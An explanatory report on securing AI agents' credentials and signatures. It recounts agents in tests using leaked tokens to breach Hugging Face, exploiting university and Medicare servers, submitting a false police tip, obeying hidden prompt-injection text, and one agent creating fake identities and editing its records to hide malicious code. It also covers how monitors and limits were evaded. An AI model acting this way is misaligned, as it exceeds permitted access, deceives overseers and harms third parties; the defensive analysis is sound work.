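In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, AI agents used other people's credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models were taking a test of hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, when they got onto the internet. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 10 July one agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset and shared them with other agents.

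Over the next three days, the agents combined these credentials with software flaws to get further into Hugging Face, where they obtained more powerful internal credentials. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* adds that the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

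OpenAI's agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens on two days in May while working on other tasks. After the July break-in, OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The security company GitGuardian observed that, apart from the attacker's identity, the incident report could have described any breach of the past decade. Defences against human thieves should therefore work against agents too, if companies put them in place.

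Either kind of thief can find many exposed credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys, on the public part of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites this figure along with an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, but only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid, so the 28.65 million figure probably overstates how many secrets a thief could use.

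A working API key that leaks may stay usable for a long time. API keys, the bearer tokens that programs use to reach online services, often have no expiry date, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*.

### Three weeks on METR's account

In March 2026, outside attackers stole an API key from METR, the AI testing non-profit. METR (2026) distinguishes this case from agents hacking during its evaluations. A METR researcher had put a control panel for agents on a public server, behind a login page. An AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its API key, and the agent supplied it.

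The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits worth around $600,000. METR didn't notice because its own tests use so much computing that heavy traffic and odd errors were normal, and because its usage dashboard left out some of the relevant data. The model developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and had offered no way to set a spending limit on the key.

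A small company would notice the bill from a stolen API key. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that somebody spent two days in February 2026 using a key stolen from three developers in Mexico. The account is based on a post by one of the developers and doesn't identify the thief.

A key like METR's would have given an escaped agent three weeks of free reasoning from commercial models, which would greatly reduce C, the agent's total spending. The agent would still need a server to run on.

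A rogue agent might also buy access from professional account thieves. *LLMjacking*, an article on the developer site DEV Community, describes a criminal group called Storm-2139 that abused stolen access to several companies' AI services on a large scale. Microsoft sued the group in January 2025, accusing it of reselling that access.

The size of this market is uncertain. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that data traded by criminals over the previous year included ChatGPT logins saved on 101,134 infected devices. That count is old, and it covers logins on offer, so it doesn't show how many people bought one or how many logins still worked.

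### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

No theft of a Web Bot Auth signing key appears to have been publicly reported. The closest precedent is from 2023, when human hackers stole a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the US government linked to China, used the key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

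The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that stayed in use too long. A separate error in Microsoft's software let a key for consumer accounts sign tokens for business email. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

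Microsoft also failed to detect the forged tokens. The State Department found the intrusion in its own mail logs and alerted Microsoft.

A provider that signs for all its agents with one key would face a similar problem. If thieves copied OpenAI's key, they could send requests directly to websites while posing as ChatGPT, and OpenAI would see none of them. Sites might notice that the requests came from unfamiliar internet addresses, which is one reason to keep checking addresses as well as signatures. OpenAI could replace the key, but only if somebody realised it had leaked.

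In September 2024, Microsoft reported that it had moved the signing keys for its main login systems into dedicated security hardware and was replacing them automatically.

### Making a copied token useless

A service can limit the damage from a stolen token by making it expire quickly. If the attacker in the METR incident used the stolen key at a steady rate, each hour of use cost about $1,200. A one-hour token would have limited the loss to roughly that amount if the attacker had copied it and left. But the agent's software would need a way to get a new token every hour, and the attacker, who had set up lasting access to the server, could have collected each new token as it arrived.

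Another defence is to tie the token to a key, so that the token alone is useless. One standard method, DPoP, is short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The bookkeeping firm's agent could use it with its model provider like this:

1. The agent's software makes a signing key and a matching public key.
2. It requests a token and signs the request.
3. The provider issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
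4. With each later request, the software sends the token and a newly signed note stating the method, the web address and the time.
5. The provider checks the note's signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

Someone who finds this token in a public dataset can't complete the fourth step. If Hugging Face had accepted only this kind of token, the 14 exposed credentials would probably have been useless to OpenAI's agents, unless the users had published their signing keys too.

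Many agent tools still use ordinary secrets. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security study of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, which found that 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens that stay the same until someone changes them, while 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth tokens expire and can have narrow permissions, but they are also bearer tokens unless the service adds something like DPoP.

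### Moving the key out of the agent's reach

Tying a token to a key protects against theft only if the key isn't stolen too. If the key is in a file on the same computer as the token, malicious software can copy both. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software-building tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also directed AI tools it found on those machines to search for secrets, though the tools did not initiate the theft.

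A security chip prevents this kind of copying. The chip creates the signing key internally and provides no command for reading it out. The agent's software sends the chip the text to be signed and gets a signature back. Someone who copies every file on the computer still doesn't have the key. Many laptops have such a chip, and cloud companies rent out larger versions for servers.

The firm could also put the key on a separate computer used only for signing, which can check each request against rules before it signs. For example, it might sign only requests to the hosting company and two other suppliers, allow one order a day, and keep a record of everything it signs. An intruder on the agent's server could still ask for signatures, but would get only the ones the rules allow.

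One signing service may hold the keys of thousands of agents, so a thief who broke into it could do far more damage than one who broke into a single agent's server.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines these defences. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a key kept on their phone or computer instead of a password. A passkey works at only one site, and the browser checks the site, so a fake login page can't use it. But logging in with a passkey normally requires a person to touch a sensor or enter a code each time, which an agent can't do.

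In Ganesan's design, the authenticator is a separate program that the agent can't control. If the bookkeeping firm wants to use it with the hosting company, the authenticator has the security chip create a key for the hosting company alone. It then shows the manager a plain-language mandate, which the manager signs with a passkey. Mandates in this design can cover any action, not just purchases. The hosting company stores the agent's public key and links it to the firm's account.

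When the agent later wants to order a server:

1. The hosting company sends a challenge, a random value that it will accept once.
2. The program that runs the agent reads the site's address from the encrypted connection. The model can't supply a different address.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and allows this action at this site.
4. If the mandate requires approval for orders, the manager sees the details on a phone and approves this one with a passkey.
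5. The security chip signs a record of the site, the challenge, the action and a counter that rises with every signature.
6. The hosting company checks the record and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

If the counter fails to rise, somebody may have cloned the key, so the hosting company revokes the credential. The company can also require a minimum level of key protection. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys stored in ordinary software to keys in a sealed part of a cloud computer that also isolates the agent's code. A laptop with a security chip would usually reach the third level.

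Under this design, METR's attacker could not have got the key by asking the agent for it, because the agent would never have had it. Ganesan checks the design against five other incidents from 2025 and 2026 and thinks it would have blocked three, including the Nx theft, and limited the damage from the other two. Another of the three was Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to publish infected copies of their software. Shai-Hulud would have failed because a person would have had to approve each publication.

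Those judgements come from reading the incident reports. Ganesan has not built the full system, so nobody has measured how it performs or how carefully people read the approval requests. Services would also have to support the system. For those that don't, the authenticator can keep an ordinary token and use it on the agent's behalf. This hides the token from the model, but anyone who obtained it elsewhere could still use it.

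### Why hardware doesn't stop an intruder from signing

A security chip signs the text that software on the computer sends to it. If an intruder takes over that software, the chip will sign the intruder's requests too, because it can't detect that they come from someone else.

The Agent Authenticator is meant to solve this by signing only for programs it started itself. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't verify which program requested a signature, and that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat the check. The design's threat model excludes such intruders on developers' machines. OpenAI's agents gained that level of control over at least one Hugging Face server, so a capable rogue agent might well gain it on a laptop. The sealed cloud environment should hold up better because it isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer.

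Hardware does change what happens after the owner discovers the intruder. Suppose an intruder controls the bookkeeping firm's server for three days before the firm removes the intruder and blocks the way it got in.

| Where the firm keeps its key | What the intruder can do during the three days | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In a file | Sign anything | Sign anything until sites stop accepting the key |
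| In a security chip | Sign anything | Use signatures it made in advance |
| In a signing service that sets the date itself | Get the signatures its rules allow | Use the last of them until they expire |
| In an Agent Authenticator that requires approval for orders | Anything in the mandate that needs no approval | Almost nothing, because each new signature needs a new challenge |

The chip-only arrangement is vulnerable to signatures made in advance. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's software includes the time and expiry in the text it sends for signing, so an intruder could have the chip sign requests dated next month. At ten signatures a second, it would have about 2.6 million after three days. To cancel them all, the firm would have to withdraw the key, just as if the intruder had copied it.

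The manager's approval is the strongest protection against an intruder on the agent's computer, because the passkey is on a different device. It works only if the manager reads the request, and someone who approves forty orders a day may approve some without reading them.

None of this helps against a thief who logs in to the firm's account with the hosted browser company, because that company will sign the thief's requests. The firm has to protect the login, for example with a passkey, and the browser company has to watch for unusual use.

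### Weaknesses in the algorithms

All these defences assume that nobody can calculate a signing key from its public key. In the toy version of RSA, the public key is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 33. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2 and 10, which multiply to 20. The signing key is 7, the number below 20 that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20.

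If someone found a fast way to compute a private key from its public key, security chips would not help, because the thief would not need access to the chip. Replacing the key with another of the same type would not help either. Web Bot Auth would be an easy target, since operators publish their public keys for anyone to fetch.

This became a practical concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards contain newer algorithms, designed to withstand quantum computers, that rely on different mathematics.

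The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and neither had the US government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies warned on 2 December of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". NIST's statement the next day also named no algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

Ed25519, the algorithm OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT's requests, is therefore not publicly known to be affected, but there are reasons to suspect that it is. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples included EdDSA, the family Ed25519 belongs to, and all but two elliptic curves, the mathematical structures that many modern signatures depend on.

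In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that Ed25519 and P-256, another widely used curve, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. One of his reasons is that the NSA still allows RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary choices. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so the omission of Ed25519 doesn't mean it is insecure.

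Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed on the discoveries. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice on what to assume about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", which would cover both Ed25519 and Valsorda's temporary alternatives. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) agrees with Valsorda about P-256 but points out that no public paper explains what is wrong with it.

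Even if Valsorda is right, an attack may be too expensive for most thieves at first. The government has said there is no "immediate and widespread threat", which he thinks may mean that few organisations could afford such an attack. An escaped agent could still steal an exposed token far more cheaply.

Operators can prepare by changing algorithms. RFC 9421, the signing standard that Web Bot Auth uses, already includes P-384 and RSA, so an operator could switch to either as soon as sites accept it. The lasting solution is a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-DSA, a NIST standard. Its smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so every signed request would be larger. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

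If Ed25519 were broken, OpenAI would have to remove its Ed25519 key from its directory as well as add a new kind of key, because a forger could keep using the old one for as long as sites accepted it. ChatGPT's signatures would then fail at any site that couldn't yet check the new kind.

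## Stopping a credentialed agent from being hijacked or misbehaving

The bookkeeping firm's agent can misuse the firm's signing key without anyone stealing it. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads, or the agent can choose a harmful way to finish an ordinary task. Either way, the firm's own software signs a request the firm never wanted.

### From a hidden instruction to a signed order

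Suppose the manager asks the agent to compare hosting companies, rent one server and have the login details sent to the manager's email address. An attacker has posted a review on a comparison site, with part of it in white text on a white background so that people don't notice it.

1. The agent fetches the comparison page, and the hidden text goes into the model's input along with the manager's instructions.
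2. The hidden text gives a different email address for the login details and presents it as part of the ordering procedure.
3. The model follows it. The manager's words and the attacker's words are both just text in the same input, and models don't reliably distinguish instructions from material they were only meant to read.
4. The model writes an order for one server, with the attacker's address on it.
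5. The agent's software signs the order and sends it.
6. The hosting company checks the signature, takes the payment and emails the login details to the attacker.

The toy version of RSA shows why the check succeeds. Suppose the order the manager wanted condenses to 4 and the attacker's version condenses to 5. The software signs the attacker's version by raising 5 to the power 7, which leaves a remainder of 14 modulo 33. The hosting company raises 14 to the power 3 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the order it received. A signature exposes changes made after signing, but the attacker changed this order before the software signed it.

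An escaped agent without any credentials could use this method to get a server. In a July 2026 test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent planted malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up and carry them out. AISI found no resulting harm.

### An attack on a shopping agent

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) used prompt injection to attack a shopping agent they had built with AP2, Google's payment protocol. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025. In every trial, its task was to buy basketball shoes for outdoor use.

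In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a shoe's product description telling the agent to rank that shoe first. The agent obeyed in all ten trials. The shoe clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand, in six trials and partly fitted the request in the other four. In ten trials without the hidden instruction, the agent never put an irrelevant product first.

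In the second attack, a malicious user asked the agent for other customers' stored details. The agent disclosed another customer's data in two of ten trials and partly complied in three more. In a typical failure, the user claimed to be someone else, and the agent fetched that person's data without verifying the claim.

Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as about 69%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. The agent also seems to have had none of the injection filters that Debi and colleagues recommend. The results therefore show that hijacking is possible despite valid mandates, but are a poor guide to how often a well-defended commercial agent would fail.

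The ranking attack did not get as far as a purchase. In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues tested, the user has to approve the shopping cart before paying, and they didn't test whether people would notice the wrong shoe. Mandates can also set limits on purchases made while the user is away, and some of these limits would have caught the attack.

| Check | Would it stop the promoted shoe? |
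|---|---|
| Signatures on the mandates | No, because all of them are genuine |
| Price limit | Only if the shoe costs too much |
| List of permitted merchants | Only if the dishonest merchant isn't on it |
| List of permitted product codes | Yes, unless the user took the codes from the hijacked agent |
| User's approval of the cart | Only if the user notices that something is wrong |

Approval is least useful in cases like the four where the shoe partly matched the request, because the cart shows a plausible shoe at a plausible price and the user never sees the better ones the agent ranked below it.

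No mandate check would have stopped the data leak, because it happened before there was anything to buy. The system needed ordinary code to restrict each logged-in customer to their own records, so that manipulating the model couldn't lift the restriction.

### A thousand hijacks in a million sessions

Suppose a better-defended agent follows a hidden instruction in 0.1% of the sessions in which it reads one. In a million such sessions, about 1,000 would end in a hijack. The attacker could take up to $200,000 if the agent in each hijacked session held a payment token limited to $200, or up to $5 million if it held an ordinary card number with $5,000 of available credit.

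The attacker may also get more than one try at each user. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1%:

| Attempts on each user | Chance that at least one works | Users hijacked out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
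| 1,000 | 63% | about 632,000 |

Real attempts aren't independent. A failed instruction repeated word for word may fail again for the same reason, which would make retries less useful than the table suggests. But an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording.

An average can hide this second problem. If testers try 1,000 different instructions on an agent, and one works every time while the rest never work, the average success rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the one that works can put it on every page and hijack every agent that reads it. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which defences were running.

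An escaped agent trying to get onto one server needs only one successful hijack. At a 0.1% success rate, the first would come, on average, after about 1,000 exposures, and a popular page could provide that many in a day.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Some agents do things their operators didn't want even though nobody has tampered with their instructions. Three organisations disclosed cases in 2026 in which agents acted this way towards real websites and people during testing or training.

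In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

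Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. It also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact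 and attributed most of them to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics service without using a private account or password. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching public healthcare costs and that the service lets anyone view its statistics without logging in. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, according to OpenAI's email to the agency, as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

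*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also says it wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account doesn't confirm. Neither side has found evidence that it accessed patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

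AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That means about 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%).

Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. After its first attempt, the agent created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

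The 21% comes from tests in which AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside it. But agents also went outside the challenge in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

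Anthropic's own monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found a much lower rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report released with it), reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. If each completion carried the same independent risk, a task with 100 completions would have up to about a 1% chance of one or more circumventions.

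### Would a signature have stopped them?

Nobody appears to have reported that any of this traffic was signed, and most of it probably wasn't. Companies have mainly added signatures to products such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, but these agents were running in internal tests. AISI's agent sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

If the traffic had been signed, the signatures would have been genuine. An Australian agency that checked them would have seen a well-known operator, OpenAI, visiting a public page, and would have had no reason to refuse. The harm was in the contents of the request, which a signature check doesn't detect.

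Signatures could have helped more with the police form. A tip line has to accept unsigned visitors, since witnesses may want to stay anonymous, but it has little use for tips from AI agents. If Anthropic's software had signed all of Claude's requests, the police could have refused forms from signed agents without turning away any people. This would work because Claude was not trying to hide, and because signing software runs outside the model, so the model can't simply omit the signature.

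An agent that wants to hide can look for another way out. AISI's agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Its fake identities were ordinary accounts, and it left instructions that let later agents in the same test reuse what it had set up. GitHub could have prevented the reuse by tying each account to a signing key on the first agent's computer, but if the agent could copy the key, it might have shared that too.

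### Finding out whose agent it was

Signatures are better suited to tracing, and the delays in these cases suggest that faster tracing would be useful.

| | False police tip | Medicare portal | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 18 July | 18 June | 25 to 28 July |
| When the operator noticed | 28 September, 72 days later | Mid-August, about two months later | 28 July |
| When it told those affected | 7 October, 81 days after the tip | 10 September, 84 days after the access | Before it published its report |

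The Medicare service could have used a signature in its logs to identify OpenAI on the day of the breach, but only if someone had noticed the breach, and the government learned of it from OpenAI's email. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police were also unaware of the false tip until Anthropic told them. Investigators can use a signature to work out whom to call, but neither organisation had started investigating when the AI company contacted it.

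Knowing the name doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The agency received OpenAI's email in a public inbox on 10 September, and staff read it the next day. The agency passed it to Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

Signatures could save the operator more time than they would save the victim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read and did. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million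 with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

If a victim had been able to send Anthropic a signed request, with its time and key, Anthropic could have looked up that moment instead of searching 481 million transcripts. An operator could also keep its own record of every signature, which would list the outside sites its agents had contacted. That record would have missed these four cases unless the test system forced all outgoing traffic through the signing software. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access, so it would have had no reason to set up signing for them.

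### Limiting what the agent can do

Before the police tip, Anthropic had given Claude written rules that the model had to interpret. An operator can instead enforce limits in the software that carries out the model's actions. If that software had allowed only GET requests, Claude could have written the tip but probably not submitted it, because web forms like the one Claude used normally use POST.

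A read-only agent can still leak information, because opening a web page means sending a request for its address, and an address can contain data. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) got Claude's ordinary chat assistant to send an attacker Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions through its web-browsing tools, while the conversation looked harmless. The tool that opens pages was designed only to read them. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

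Limiting the agent to a few approved sites would keep it from reaching an attacker's server, but it wouldn't have protected the Medicare service, which an agent researching healthcare costs has a good reason to visit. The software enforcing these limits should also check where a short link leads before opening it. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

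For the bookkeeping firm, the most useful limit might be on where the order form lets login details be sent. If the hosting company sent them only to the address already on the firm's account, and the agent had no permission to change that address, the attack in the white text would fail. The agent could still be hijacked, but the attacker would gain nothing, and the firm would have a server it had meant to buy anyway.

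Narrow permissions reduce the operator's flexibility. An agent that can't submit forms can't book a flight or contact a supplier, which are the kinds of tasks operators buy agents to do.

### Asking a person first

An operator can let the agent do routine work alone and have a person approve risky steps, such as payments, new accounts and messages to strangers. A reviewer would probably have stopped the police tip, since it was written as though it came from a witness.

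The project's maintainer, who had no connection with AISI's test, stopped the malicious code. The agent had used fake identities to try to win the maintainer over. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Approval also takes time. Suppose each request takes ten seconds to read and people catch 90% of hijacks. Across the million exposed sessions, reviewing one step in every session would take about 2,800 hours and stop 900 hijacks, or roughly three hours per hijack. If only a tenth of the sessions involve a risky step, and all the hijacks are among them, reviewing one step in only those sessions would take less than 20 minutes per hijack. People would probably read more carefully too, because they would see a tenth as many requests.

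The approval screen has to be outside the model's control, as in AP2, and it has to show the detail that would reveal an attack. In the hosting example, a screen that showed only the server, the price and the seller would look correct. The manager could catch the attack only if the screen also showed where the login details would go.

### Checking orders outside the model

Ordinary code can still check an order against the mandate even if an attacker has completely confused the model. But the attacker's order for one server would pass unless the mandate also specified the email address for the login details.

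These checks need someone to foresee what could go wrong. Nobody at Anthropic had thought to rule out form submissions, and a mandate written by the same people would probably have had the same gap. A mandate that lists what the agent may do is safer than one that lists what it may not, because anything its author forgot to list is forbidden.

Mandates also cover only actions that pass through the checking software. The agents that broke into the university's server and the Medicare service used web requests, so a mandate for purchases would not have applied to either.

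### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring can catch actions that nobody thought to forbid. The operator is in the best position to monitor an agent, because it can see what the model has read and what the model is about to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

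Bot Mutiny reports that after the October cases, Anthropic also built tools that blocked all of those cases in testing. That is a weak test, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

General security monitoring can be slow to catch a misbehaving agent. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, which is unusual on any network, and stopped the tests within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had already been going on for up to three days. AISI said that monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing such monitoring.

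A website has much less information than the operator does, but it can judge a request by its contents without knowing whether an AI wrote it. The false homicide tip, which an AI had written, carried no name or contact details, and the police site's records show that it was marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

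## Vetting operators, and the trade in verified identities

An escaped agent can sign its requests with its own key, published at a domain name that costs about ten dollars a year. A site that accepts every valid signature will let the agent in.

To keep such an agent out, the site's owner has to accept only agents from trusted operators. The owner could investigate each operator, but few owners have the staff for that, so most would rely on someone else's list of approved operators. How well signatures exclude rogue agents then depends on how hard it is to get onto the list.

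### How operators get onto the lists

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) is a draft of a standard format for registries, the public lists of key directories that Cloudflare proposed in 2025. It has no rules about whom a registry should admit or when to recheck them, and under the draft, sites should not treat operators' descriptions of their own agents as verified.

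Cloudflare has an application form for its list of signed agents. Lee says a signed agent must be directed by end users, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Lee doesn't mention any check of company papers or identity documents. Annual applications to Cloudflare's bot directory have grown about sevenfold since 2023, and the company has built an automated review process, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026).

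Cloudflare's older programme, for bots that work for a single company, also required a minimum level of traffic. A January 2025 copy of its *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that the bot would show up in Cloudflare's samples. A rogue agent could reach that daily volume by sending one request every 86 seconds.

Cloudflare removes any admitted service that breaks the requirements, according to its *Signed agents*. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that Cloudflare delists entries whose traffic stops and relists them when it resumes. These checks cover a bot's behavior, and Cloudflare doesn't appear to recheck who owns the business behind it.

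Visa asks more of a company that wants its agent to make real payments. Visa says the company must become an approved participant in Visa Intelligent Commerce, its programme for agent payments, and complete related certification. But VentureBeat reported in October 2025 that Visa did not give its criteria or say whether it charges for approval, and declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. Merchants therefore can't judge how hard it would be for a rogue agent to pass the vetting. Mastercard also requires agents to register, but it didn't explain in its announcement of Agent Pay what an applicant has to prove.

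| List | What an applicant must show | Who checks | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent's own key directory) | Control of a web address | Nobody | None |
| Draft registry | Whatever the list's keeper asks for | The keeper, if anyone | None required |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Valid signatures, direction by end users, compliance with its policy | Cloudflare | Removal for breaking the rules |
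| Visa's agent programme | Visa's approval and certification | Visa | Not stated |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Registration | Mastercard | Not stated |

These programmes are too new for anyone to have measured how often they admit the wrong applicant. Software signing has a much longer record.

### The market for code-signing certificates

Software developers sign their programs so that Windows can show users who published them. A company called a certificate authority checks a developer's identity and issues a code-signing certificate, which ties the developer's name to a public key. As with an agent's signature, the certificate identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Criminals want certificates because Windows and antivirus software are less likely to block a signed program.

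*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined 111 certificates that had signed malware. It classed 72 as having keys stolen from honest developers, generally because the certificates had also signed harmless programs. Criminals had obtained another 22 by impersonating real people or companies, including a Korean delivery firm, and five more through shell companies.

A year later, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, described a market where criminals could buy certificates that had never belonged to an honest developer. They searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading sellers, who all claimed to get their certificates directly from certificate authorities. The two most active charged $350 to $500 for a standard certificate. One seller kept several company names ready and let the customer choose.

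Another seller opened an online shop, and Kozák and colleagues recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them. The seller said they were all in the names of British companies. Kozák and colleagues found malware signed with five certificates that matched the shop's stock by date, issuer and country. The companies named on these certificates were young, and some were only about a month old when they got a certificate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the seller had set up these companies or impersonated them.

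Kozák and colleagues found that about 60% of the abused certificates whose signing dates they could establish had been used to sign malware within a month of being issued. Thieves would find that hard to achieve, since they have to take whatever keys are available, old or new. The researchers concluded that by 2017 buying certificates had become more common than stealing them. Rogue agents might also switch from stealing to buying if operators get better at protecting their signing keys.

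### What stricter vetting changed

From February 2017, stricter Microsoft rules required certificate authorities to verify each applicant's legal identity, check it against a list of known bad publishers, and make developers keep their keys on secure hardware. Kim and colleagues read the policies of the ten largest authorities that year and found that only Certum was following the rules. The shop in Kozák and colleagues' study was operating that autumn.

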